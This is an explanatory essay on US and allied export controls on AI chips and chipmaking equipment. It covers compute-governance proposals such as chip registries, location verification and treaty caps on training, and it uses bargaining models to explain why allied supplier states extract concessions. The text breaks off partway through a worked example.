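# Why allied suppliers bargain over AI chip controls and what that costs safety governance

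## What are AI chip controls, and which steps do the allies supply?

AI chip controls are government rules that ban, or require a licence for, sales of advanced chips, chipmaking machines, parts or services to certain countries or buyers. The United States has the most extensive controls, aimed mainly at China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issued the first broad version in October 2022 and has revised it several times since. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the US government says it wants to keep China from obtaining advanced chips, the ability to produce them, and the computing and AI applications that depend on them.

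The United States cannot make AI chip controls work alone. American firms design the leading AI chips and build many of the machines that make them, but no American firm builds the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and two Korean firms make most of the memory that AI processors need. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea are supplier states, meaning US allies whose firms supply a step in chipmaking that is hard to replace. Taiwan matters too because its foundry TSMC makes most of the world's leading AI chips, but the disputes over chipmaking machines and memory have mainly involved the other three.

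### From design to data centre

An AI chip starts as a design file. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the processors that train and run large AI models, and AMD, also American, is a smaller rival. Their engineers use electronic design automation software to turn a description of a circuit into a layout that a factory can make. American firms such as Cadence sell much of this software. Neither Nvidia nor AMD owns a chip factory, so they send their designs to a foundry, usually TSMC, a company that makes chips designed by other firms.

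The foundry builds the chip in layers on a silicon disc called a wafer. For each layer, one machine deposits a thin film and another coats it with photoresist, a chemical that changes when light hits it. A lithography machine then projects the circuit pattern onto the photoresist. A developer washes away part of the photoresist, and an etching machine cuts the pattern into the film below. The foundry repeats this cycle dozens of times.

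TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* puts chipmakers' spending on manufacturing equipment at $136.2 billion in 2025. The Dutch firm ASML led with $27.5 billion, followed by Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA. Three of those five are American, but Dutch and Japanese firms dominate some steps. ASML held 95% of the lithography market in 2025, according to a summary of equity research on the investor site Longport. The same summary gives Lam 43% of dry etching, Tokyo Electron 20% and Applied Materials 19%. Tokyo Electron also holds 91% of the market for machines that coat wafers with photoresist and develop it, according to the investor-research site Envalith. These market shares are second-hand and could be off by a few points, but there is little doubt about the ranking. Deposition is more evenly spread, with Applied Materials, Lam, Tokyo Electron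 and Japan's Kokusai Electric all selling machines for it.

AI chips carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor so that it doesn't sit waiting for data. Only three companies make HBM in quantity. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix took 50% of HBM revenue, Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research figures in The Korea Herald's *Samsung narrows gap with SK hynix in HBM market in Q2* (2026). Samsung may since have taken the lead. The investment bank Bernstein used Korean export statistics to estimate third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK Hynix, as 권 (2026) reported in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*. For controls, the order of the two Korean firms matters less than their combined share, which was more than four-fifths on the Counterpoint figures. Together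 they also held about two-thirds of third-quarter revenue in DRAM, the wider class of working memory that includes HBM, according to TrendForce data reported by 박 (2026) in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*.

Packaging joins processor and memory into one unit. TSMC does much of this for AI chips itself, and specialist packaging and testing firms do the rest. According to 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, BIS has approved 24 such firms worldwide, six of them Korean, to confirm that a chip falls below the controlled level. Finished units go into servers, which are installed in data centres by the thousand or the hundred thousand. A data centre in one country can rent its computing power to customers in another, which is a problem for any rule that stops chips at a border.

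### Why EUV has one maker, and how older machines keep up

Lithography is where the allies' position is strongest, and the reason is physical. The finest pattern a machine can print in a single exposure follows a simple relation:

half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next in a regular pattern. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and k₁, which stands for everything else in the process, cannot fall below 0.25 for a single exposure. Immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres and hold a film of water between lens and wafer, which raises the aperture to 1.35. The smallest half-pitch they can print in a single exposure is therefore about 36 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres, so even though the standard model has a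 smaller aperture of 0.33, its smallest half-pitch is about 10 nanometres.

Air and glass absorb light of that wavelength, so an EUV machine runs in a vacuum and steers the light with extremely smooth mirrors. A powerful laser produces the light by hitting tiny droplets of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second. ASML spent decades and billions of euros on this, with money from its largest customers, while its Japanese rivals Nikon and Canon gave up. ASML buys the optics from Carl Zeiss and the lasers from Trumpf, German companies that are each the only source, according to the anonymous website The Machine Behind AI. A newcomer would have to reproduce those suppliers' parts as well as the machine. It would then have to wait for chipmakers to qualify the new tool, which takes a leading factory two to four years, according to the same site.

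Without EUV, a single exposure can't print patterns finer than roughly 36 nanometres, but the Chinese foundry SMIC gets below that limit by making each dense pattern in several steps. It makes chips on what the industry calls a 7-nanometre process, a trade label for chips whose tightest wiring has a half-pitch of about 20 nanometres. In one method, the factory splits a dense pattern into two sparser ones and prints them one after the other, slightly offset. In another, it prints a coarse line, deposits a film on both its sides, and etches the original line away, leaving two thin lines. Either method halves the spacing, to about 18 nanometres, and a second round can halve it again. The extra steps on each layer create more chances for a defect and reduce the number of wafers each machine can process in a day. Each pattern must also land almost exactly on the last one, which is why export rules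 sort immersion machines by how precisely they overlay one exposure on another.

Repeated exposure makes a factory depend more on deposition and etching, so controls on those machines matter more to a chipmaker without EUV than to one with it. SMIC's 7-nanometre lines use lithography scanners from ASML (the NXT:2000i class) and Nikon (the NSR-S631E), and China has no domestic equivalent for volume production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*.

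### What Japan and South Korea add

Nikon's sales are small, but it is the only firm outside the Netherlands whose immersion machines are used on those lines. If the Netherlands banned sales to China and Japan did not, Chinese buyers could still turn to Nikon. Tokyo Electron's coating and developing machines have few substitutes, and in etching it is the obvious replacement for Lam and Applied Materials if American rules keep those two out of China.

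Japanese firms also supply lithography materials and inspection tools. JSR makes photoresists, and in 2021 it bought Inpria, which specializes in metal-oxide resists for EUV. LaPedus writes in *The Latest News In Lithography* that a sale of JSR would have major implications for the chip supply chain, but that metal-oxide resists have struggled to win much of the EUV market. According to *The Machine Behind AI*, another Japanese company, Lasertec, has a near-monopoly on inspecting the masks that carry EUV patterns.

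South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix make the memory that Chinese AI chips need, and they also own large memory factories in China, Samsung in Xi'an and SK Hynix in Wuxi and Dalian. Those factories run on American, Dutch and Japanese machines, so a rule that keeps such machines out of China affects the two Korean companies as well as Chinese ones, unless Washington exempts them. For some years it did, through an authorisation called Validated End User status.

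### Four legal tools

The simplest instrument is the licence requirement. A firm that wants to ship a controlled item must first apply to BIS, which may approve the application, refuse it or attach terms. In 2025 BIS told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20, a chip the company had designed to fall just under earlier limits. In August BIS approved the H20 and AMD's MI308 for China on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds, according to the Congressional Research Service. The strictness of a licence requirement therefore depends on BIS's policy for granting licences. For the most sensitive goods, BIS announces a "presumption of denial", which in practice is close to a ban.

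The Entity List names companies and institutions to which exporters may not ship specified items without a licence. Huawei was added in 2019, SMIC in 2020 and the memory maker YMTC in 2022. Its weakness is that it covers only the buyers it names. In November 2020 Huawei sold its Honor phone business to a Chinese government consortium. BIS did not list Honor after the sale, and Honor resumed buying foreign technology. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), which leads China's effort to make HBM, was still unlisted in September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service.

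Both tools are straightforward when the goods are American. The other two extend US authority to foreign goods. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2024), the Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) can cover an item made abroad if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose key equipment is such a product. The item need not contain any American components. Each version of the rule also sets a condition on where the item is going or who will use it. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* explains that the United States claims the right to control SK Hynix's and Samsung's HBM sales to China because both companies use American machines to make all their chips.

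Under the de minimis threshold, by contrast, a foreign product falls under US rules when controlled American content makes up more than a set share of its value. "Controlled" content means parts that would themselves need a US licence for the product's destination. BIS's *Part 734*, the regulation that defines the reach of US export law, sets the share at 25% for most destinations, including China, and 10% for a few, such as Iran and North Korea. For certain products it is zero.

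ASML's NXT:1980i, an older immersion machine, shows how these rules work. ASML assembles it in the Netherlands, and its light comes from an excimer laser. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that ASML usually gets these lasers from Cymer, its San Diego subsidiary, and Japan's Gigaphoton. Suppose that a Cymer laser and other controlled American parts make up 10% of the machine's value (an invented figure). Under the ordinary 25% threshold, the machine is outside US law, and ASML needs no US permission to ship it to Shanghai.

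In October 2023 BIS cut the threshold for this class of machine to zero when the buyer makes advanced chips. A Dutch company then needed an American licence to ship a Dutch machine to such a buyer in China if the machine contained even one controlled American part. The zero threshold does not apply if the exporting country controls the machine itself, an exception that in effect encouraged allies to adopt their own controls. According to a footnote in the regulation, Japan added such equipment to its own control list in July 2023 and the Netherlands followed in September 2024. Once the Netherlands had done so, this particular American licence requirement lapsed and the decision returned to Dutch officials.

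The December 2024 rules gave Washington another way to control foreign chipmaking machines. They cover a machine bound for certain Chinese chipmakers if it contains even one chip from a plant that uses American equipment, as almost every modern machine does. BIS exempted exports from the Netherlands and Japan from the licence requirement, but not exports from South Korea. The requirement therefore does not currently apply to ASML or Tokyo Electron, but Washington could impose it by removing their countries' exemptions.

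### The US rules since 2022

- October 2022: BIS required licences for the fastest AI processors, for items going into Chinese supercomputers, and for machines going to China's advanced factories. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 with a slower link between chips (400 gigabytes a second on the A800, against 600 on the A100). In January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed with Washington to align their machine controls.

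- October 2023: New measures of a chip's total performance and of its performance for its size brought the A800 and H800 under control. A companion rule, BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), revised the machine controls. Fear of stockpiling shaped how BIS issued these early rules, according to GAO's *Export Controls*, a report by the US government's auditor.

- December 2024: BIS restricted HBM for the whole of China and, through BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024), created two new versions of the FDPR, one for listed types of machine and one for particular chipmakers. The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) counts 24 types of equipment, three software tools and 140 companies newly on the Entity List.

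- January 2025: The outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted the whole world into three tiers for access to AI chips, and a further rule, BIS (2025), on the checks that foundries and packagers must make. In May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule.

- Later in 2025: BIS imposed a licence requirement on chip-design software and withdrew it in July, after China agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets. In September it removed the Samsung and SK Hynix factories in China from Validated End User status, with effect from the end of the year.

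- November 2026: BIS moved against remote access, the renting of computing power from data centres outside China. The purpose, in the words of BIS (2026), is to ensure that "remote computing arrangements" in third countries do not defeat the existing restrictions.

The last of these is the largest addition since 2024. It took effect on 19 November, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes its main parts. A supplier anywhere in the world needs a licence if it knows that its AI chips will go into a data centre, or a linked group of them, that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it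 handles. An Nvidia H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s, which is small compared with a modern training cluster. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. BIS also extended licence requirements for AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion, and formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule.

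### Controls on chips and controls on machines

Chip controls limit how much computing power Chinese firms can buy or rent now. Washington can run most of them alone because the chip designers are American and TSMC depends on American technology and customers. Memory is the exception, because South Korean firms make most high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

Controls on chipmaking machines determine how many chips China will be able to make for itself in later years, but the United States has much less authority over these machines. It has no lithography machine of its own to withhold. It has several machines for etching and deposition, but a ban that binds only Lam and Applied Materials may simply send Chinese orders to Tokyo Electron. American and allied suppliers all earn large sums in China. Applied Materials, Lam and KLA booked a combined $19 billion there in 2025, and ASML drew around 30% of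 its revenue from the country, Tom's Hardware reports. Five Japanese equipment makers sold ¥1.47 trillion ($9.11 billion) of goods to China in their latest fiscal year, according to Nikkei figures cited by TrendForce (2026). That was 12% less than the year before, and sales by the three that make wafer-stage tools fell nearly 20%.

Unlike a chip, a lithography or etching machine needs constant calibration, software updates and spare parts after it is sold, so its maker keeps some hold over it for as long as it runs. US rules bar American toolmakers from servicing machines in China's advanced factories. ASML and Tokyo Electron were still doing so in June 2026, according to ChinaTalk, which also found that Washington had made no substantive change to its machine controls since December 2024. The changes of November 2026 concern chips, data centres and foundries. Servicing by allied companies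 is one target of the MATCH Act, a bill before Congress that would give allied governments 150 days to adopt matching controls.

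## What do AI safety proposals need from the chip supply chain?

Washington restricts chips and chipmaking machines mainly to stay ahead of China. Some AI safety researchers want to use the same supply chain to let governments see, slow or stop the training of dangerous AI systems wherever it happens. They call this compute governance, which means steering AI development by monitoring, allocating or limiting the chips used to train and run models.

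*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) was the first full statement of the case for governing AI through chips. An AI model needs data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but chips are physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make them easier to govern. Chips are detectable, because training a leading model takes thousands of them in a building that draws a great deal of power. They are excludable, because a government can keep them from a buyer. They are quantifiable, because an inspector can count both the chips and the operations they perform. Their supply chain is also very concentrated, with ASML, TSMC and Nvidia each dominating one step.

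A large cluster of chips can be detected and counted no matter who made it. But who has the chipmaking machines determines whether governments can withhold chips and whether a few companies make them all, and allied governments change who has the machines each time they allow or refuse a sale of them. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), export controls would have less leverage the more widely chip manufacturing spread.

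### What has changed since 2024

Sastry and colleagues described several options and advised governments to leave small-scale computing alone. As an example of careful scope, they cited US rules that covered only training runs of 10²⁶ operations or more, which would have cost at least $100 million in rented computing. Later proposals cover much smaller training runs. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the US threshold. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants governments to halt the development of AI much smarter than humans.

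Recent work also puts more weight on acting early. In *The Closing Window*, another MIRI paper, Barnett (2026) points out that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 AI chips to train but only a few to run. Once a developer has trained a dangerous model, it may be unable to prove to a rival government that it has deleted every copy, so the records and monitoring would have to exist before anyone trains one. Barnett calls the concentrated supply chain "a governance asset" and would restrict chipmaking machines to countries likely to comply with a future verification regime.

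Compute governance has four functions, and a concession to an ally can damage one of them while leaving another almost untouched.

### Denying or delaying a rival's capability

A government can withhold chips, or the machines that make them, to weaken or delay a rival's AI. For example, the AI Overwatch Act, a bill before Congress, would bar sales to China of processors in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Blackwell is one generation ahead of the H200, which Washington still licenses case by case.

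Denial works only if no supplier outside the controls sells a close substitute and the rival cannot make one itself within the time the controls are meant to gain. It can still work with some leakage because the gap between the two sides is what matters. For example, if American developers had ten times as much compute as Chinese ones (an invented ratio) and smuggling added 5% to the Chinese stock, the ratio would fall only to about 9.5.

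Denial can also undermine the other three functions. Sastry and colleagues observe that cutting China off gives it a stronger reason to build a supply chain without American involvement. Doing so would be very hard and slow, but the resulting chips would be outside any tracking system the United States and its allies had set up.

### Knowing where the chips are

Sastry and colleagues describe an international chip registry. Each chip would carry a unique identifier, and producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer to a ledger, which auditors could compare with the chips they find in data centres. The registry depends on every factory that can make AI chips in quantity reporting its whole output. Sastry and colleagues call unreported chips "ghost chips". They think factories are unlikely to make them, and suggest that inspectors could detect hidden production with instruments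 on the manufacturing equipment or by looking for unexplained purchases of materials.

Location verification is simpler. A server at a known place sends a chip a signal and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A chip that replies that quickly to a server in Singapore can't be in Shanghai. Engineers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100, as Dorsey (2026) notes in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*. The chip's designer must build in the function or supply the software for it. American law can require this of Nvidia and AMD, but that would give no information about chips that Huawei designs and a Chinese foundry makes.

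### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make location verification a condition of exporting advanced AI chips. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the House version in May 2025, and Senator Tom Cotton sponsored the Senate version. The Senate text gave exporters 180 days to add location verification, according to the legislative summary *Chip Security Act*. A later text, dated August 2025 and published by the House Rules Committee (2025), extended the deadline to a year but still required location verification before export.

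The March 2026 text, as Rehman (2026) quotes it in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, keeps the one-year deadline but requires only a "chip security mechanism" that enables reliable checks for diversion "to the maximum extent practicable". The Commerce Department chooses the mechanism, which can be software, firmware, hardware or periodic on-site audits. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the text does not require random or short-notice audits. This is a good objection because an audit the operator expects shows only that the chips were there that day.

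The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved this text of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to the action log in wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). By July, the plan was to include the Act in the Senate's annual defence bill with the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, according to Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Faisal reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the three bills needed, gave it on 3 December. The final text was still unpublished the next day, so the Act is not yet law, though it is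 close.

In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Then on 30 November Nvidia announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits, Faisal writes. This makes it hard to call tracking infeasible, though software that works with a willing customer may not work against a smuggler who tampers with it.

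The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that a built-in location feature could compromise the systems the chips power. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that the method protects privacy and that location checks would let BIS approve more exports, because officials would no longer have to choose between imposing broad bans and accepting large-scale diversion.

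### Verifying a limit on training

A country that agrees to limit its AI training will want proof that others are doing the same. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem in two. Inspectors must confirm that declared computing was used as claimed, and they must rule out undeclared computing, including hidden data centres. The paper describes six largely independent sources of evidence:

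- security features inside the chips
- taps on the network between chips
- sensors such as power meters
- whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The last three could start with little preparation. States could probably evade the technical ones until engineers have done much more research and testing. Chip security features also require trust in whoever made the chips, and operators might have to replace insecure chips. A verification regime may therefore need a supplier that both sides trust, as well as a small number of suppliers.

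The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted shows how strict the supply condition can become. It bans training above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring from 10²² upwards. Outside monitored sites, it allows no cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The cluster limit fits the training thresholds, since 16 H100s would take about 24 days to reach the monitoring threshold and almost seven years to reach the ban. This calculation uses figures from Sastry and colleagues, who put an H100's peak at 990 trillion operations a second and assume that training achieves 30% of it.

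By the same arithmetic, about 390 hidden H100s could reach the banned level in 100 days. That is a tiny fraction of the world's total, which was equivalent to about 15.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). A model trained at that level would be well behind today's best, but Scher and colleagues set the ceiling low because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous and because training methods keep improving. They say the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, and their treaty only works if no source outside the regime can supply enough chips for even a modest hidden site. A leak too small to matter much for denial could therefore defeat the treaty.

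Even with well-supplied inspectors, the verification methods surveyed in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) are unlikely to work against superintelligent AI, so they would have to be in place before anyone builds it.

### Giving outsiders a reason to join

A limit on training that binds only cautious countries leaves the others free to continue. Under the draft treaty, members would therefore withhold chips and chipmaking equipment from countries that stay out, and could impose sanctions on them. Countries that join could receive security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

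For this to work, members must control enough of the supply that outsiders can't buy elsewhere, and be willing to share it. Barnett suggests sharing access to chips through cloud services, which would keep the hardware in a few large data centres that inspectors can find.

China is the target of present chip controls, but in the draft treaty it leads the coalition together with the United States. A lithography machine sold to a Chinese chipmaker weakens denial in either case. If China had joined the treaty and accepted inspections, the machine would add one more factory to monitor. If China stayed out and exported chips, it could supply every other country that refused to join.

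### Where refusing sales is enough

Some of these proposals ask allied governments only to stop certain exports, and others need them to do things at home.

| Proposal | Must allies refuse sales? | What active help must they give? |
|---|---|---|
| Denying chips and machines to a rival | Yes, including parts and memory | Enforcement of their own licensing rules |
| Location verification | No | Little, unless Commerce chooses audits and auditors need access to local data centres |
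| Chip registry | Only to factories that won't report | Reporting duties for memory makers, packagers and toolmakers |
| Cap on training | Yes, to countries outside the agreement | Monitored data centres, inspections and shared intelligence |
| Rewards for joining | Yes, to countries that stay out | Computing access or security benefits for those that join |

The difference between safety proposals and sales bans is clearest with a chip registry, which could use shipment records from the three makers of high-bandwidth memory to independently check the number of AI chips that foundries report. The South Korean government would have to make Samsung and SK Hynix hand over those records, which contain sensitive commercial data. A sales ban costs the two companies revenue but doesn't require them to disclose such data to foreign officials.

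### Doubts about compute as a lever

All four functions depend on capable models needing many chips, but better algorithms keep lowering that number. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls roughly threefold or fourfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much higher estimate of 60-fold, but that is an average with subjective weights, and the analysis's median is 16-fold. At threefold a year, a capability that now takes 10²⁴ operations would take 10²² in about four years, and a developer could then train it without approval under a treaty. The same drop would take 20 months at 16-fold a year and less than 14 months at 60-fold.

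Sastry and colleagues reply that the most capable models will still need the most compute, because developers with many chips benefit from better algorithms too. This is a fair defence of denial, which depends on relative position, but it does not help a treaty meant to keep everyone below a fixed level of capability. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to restrict research on better algorithms, which they accept is controversial. They think this is possible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Barnett adds that such restrictions would be far less effective once AI systems can do the research.

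Training may also not need a large data centre. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes how a large company can link several of its own sites, or many small owners can pool their chips over the internet. Governments can still find a company's large sites, but pooling over the internet is harder to detect. Pooling works because each participant can train alone for up to 500 steps before exchanging results, with only a small loss of performance.

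Epoch AI estimates that the largest runs of this kind used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier runs. Their compute was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier, but Epoch AI thinks they are unlikely to catch up this decade. That is reassuring if the aim is to keep a rival from the frontier, but much less so for the draft treaty, because the largest of these runs had already reached about 6 × 10²³ operations, more than half of the proposed ceiling. About 25 clusters of 16 H100s, each small enough to escape monitoring, could pass the ceiling in 100 days if linking them caused no loss of efficiency. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the permitted size, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but concedes that competent adversaries might evade detection by the providers.

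Remote access lets a developer use chips that it could not import. A Chinese company that spent 100 days remotely using just under BIS's new licensing limit, about 760 H100s, could perform about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, twice the draft treaty's ceiling. But rented chips stay in a known building, and the provider can cut the customer off. Although remote access is a loophole in a policy of denying developers chips, rented chips are easier to track than sold ones. For that reason, Barnett would rather small buyers rent than own.

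Smuggling damages all four functions. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips were diverted, according to a news report that Barnett cites. At the price Scher and colleagues give, that sum would buy about 80,000 H100s, which is 0.5% of the world's stock but within Barnett's range for training a frontier model. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators on 3 December that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.

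Congress is working on two remedies for chip smuggling: the location checks in the Chip Security Act and rewards for whistleblowers who report illegal chip sales. Senator Warner (2026) announced in May that the Senate had passed the whistleblower bill. Location checks would do little about chips that smugglers have already moved, and whistleblowers will expose only some of them. Scher and colleagues would look for the rest by combining supply-chain records, power-use data, intelligence and inspections. Barnett expects tracking new chips to be considerably easier than finding those already sold, provided that only a few factories make the new ones.

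## Why does supplying an indispensable step give an ally bargaining power?

Many of these proposals need allied governments to block sales, and those governments can ask for something in return. What an ally gets depends on how much Washington loses if the ally keeps selling, and on how much the ally loses if the talks fail. If the ally's firms supply a step that is hard to replace, Washington can lose a great deal when the ally refuses to cooperate, but the ally is still vulnerable if Washington can retaliate.

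### Chokepoints under more than one government

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) gave this kind of power its usual name. Farrell and Newman argue that global networks of money, information and goods tend to concentrate because newcomers connect to whichever hub already has the most connections, whose operators then learn faster than their rivals. A government with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, as a chip registry would allow, which they call the panopticon effect. It can also cut others off, as an export ban does, which they call the chokepoint effect.

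To exploit a network's hub, a government needs legal authority over it and domestic institutions that let it use that authority. SWIFT, the messaging service through which banks arrange payments, has its headquarters near Brussels, so the United States and its European allies can exploit it fully only as long as they agree. The United States can gather information on the internet without its allies' consent, but it has no domestic institutions for cutting another state off from the internet.

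Chipmaking is more like SWIFT, because the Dutch and US governments both claim authority over ASML's machines. Farrell and Newman expect states in this position to coordinate, but their theory doesn't cover who bears the cost, which is what the allies bargain over.

Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, apply the idea of weaponized interdependence to chips and are more skeptical of it. They accept that today's chip industry is about as good a case for it as one could find, but they expect Washington to restrict more than the chokepoint requires, its partners to enforce the controls less willingly as a result, and China to use the time to adapt.

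### The weakest contributor

Export controls often behave like what economists call a weakest-link good. A sea wall is an example, because it protects a town only up to the height of its lowest stretch. If Tokyo Electron does not join an American ban on etching machines, the ban costs American firms money but does very little harm to China. American exporters complained of the same problem during the Cold War. *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse*, a critique of the US licensing system, cites a 1987 National Academy of Sciences estimate that the system cost them $9.3 billion a year.

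The comparison only works for firms that can replace one another. A chip factory needs every step of the process, so if two allies supply different steps, one ally's refusal to sell may be enough to stop production. An ally can be indispensable to a ban without making anything unique. For example, Japan's Nikon and the Dutch firm ASML both make immersion machines, so a ban on them needs both governments. Washington may also be able to bypass an ally that does make something unique. ASML depends on optics from the German firm Zeiss, so in principle the German government could stop production of ASML's machines too.

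A ban imposes heavy losses on very few companies. Lind and Mastanduno quote the chairman of SK Hynix on what would happen if his company gave up the Chinese market: "We won't be able to recover." If a ban does slow Chinese AI or weapons, every country that worries about them benefits, including any that kept selling, so each ally would like the others to give up their sales instead. Within each country, the firms that would lose know who they are, while hardly anyone's job depends on the benefit.

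Chinese retaliation could spread the losses from export controls to some firms that have nothing to do with chipmaking machines. China supplies most of the world's gallium, germanium, graphite and antimony, and it has repeatedly restricted exports of such minerals in response to US controls. It could do the same to an ally, as it has threatened to do to Japan.

### Bargaining at home and abroad

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes a national leader as negotiating at two tables, one with foreign governments and the other with domestic ministries, parties and interest groups. Any deal made abroad also needs approval at home, either through a formal vote or through the cooperation of the people who must carry it out. The government's "win-set" is the set of deals that would get this approval.

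Two governments can agree only where their win-sets, the deals each could get approved at home, overlap. A flexible government can therefore reach more agreements, but it gets worse terms because the other side can push it further. During the Panama Canal talks, the US Secretary of State warned the Panamanians several times that the treaty needed 67 votes in the Senate. A Dutch minister can similarly cite parliament and ASML, and an American official can cite Congress, where the MATCH Act is pending. If both governments limit themselves too tightly, no deal will be acceptable to both. A leader may also promise something and fail to get it approved at home, which Putnam calls involuntary defection. Japan's prime minister Sato did this to President Nixon in a dispute over textiles.

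Putnam's main example is the 1978 Bonn summit, where President Carter promised to free domestic oil prices while West Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies. In each capital, a powerful minority already wanted what the other countries were asking for and used the foreign pressure to win the argument. A deal can also change votes by offering something domestic politics can't supply, such as export jobs. For example, tariff relief for cars might win support in Tokyo for controls on chipmaking machines. But the benefit would go to carmakers while Tokyo Electron would still lose sales, so toolmakers would have every reason to keep lobbying against the controls.

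Martin (1992) argues in *Coercive Cooperation* that joint sanctions often result from governments coercing each other. Martin tested this on 99 cases since 1945 and studied four in detail, including the high-technology controls on the Soviet Union. Partners join when the leading country makes a credible commitment, above all by working through international institutions and accepting heavy costs itself.

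The US government has given allies reason to doubt its commitment. In 2025 it reversed its own restrictions on chip-design software and Nvidia's H20 within months. An ally that gives up a market has to consider that American firms may be selling there again a year later.

### A worked example

The figures here are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. Suppose denying China a machine is worth 10 to Washington and costs the ally 5 in lost sales and Chinese retaliation. If they don't agree, nothing changes and both get 0. If they agree and Washington makes the ally a side payment of *s*, Washington gets 10 − *s* and the ally gets *s* − 5. Together they gain 5 whatever the payment is, and any payment between 5 and 10 leaves both better off than no deal.

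Where they settle in that range depends on their patience and skill. For equally matched negotiators, a common assumption is that they split the gain equally:

10 − *s* = *s* − 5, so *s* = 7.5

The ally recovers its 5 and makes another 2.5, and Washington also comes out 2.5 ahead.

Now suppose that Washington will impose its own rules on the ally's firms if the talks fail. That is worth only 6 to Washington, because unwilling officials enforce badly and foreign firms start designing American parts out of their products. Lind and Mastanduno give the example of satellites, where such restrictions helped cut US firms' share of the world market from 63% to 41% between 1998 and 2005. The ally ends up at −6, since it loses the sales and has a quarrel with Washington as well. Each side now measures an agreement against these outcomes:

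(10 − *s*) − 6 = (*s* − 5) − (−6), so *s* = 1.5

The gain from agreeing is still 5, because 6 and −6 add up to 0, but the threat has moved 6 from the ally to Washington. The ally ends up at −3.5. It signs because refusing would leave it at −6, though it would prefer that Washington had never raised the matter.

Threats are rarely certain. If both sides think that Washington would act with probability *p*, a breakdown is worth 6*p* to Washington and −6*p* to the ally:

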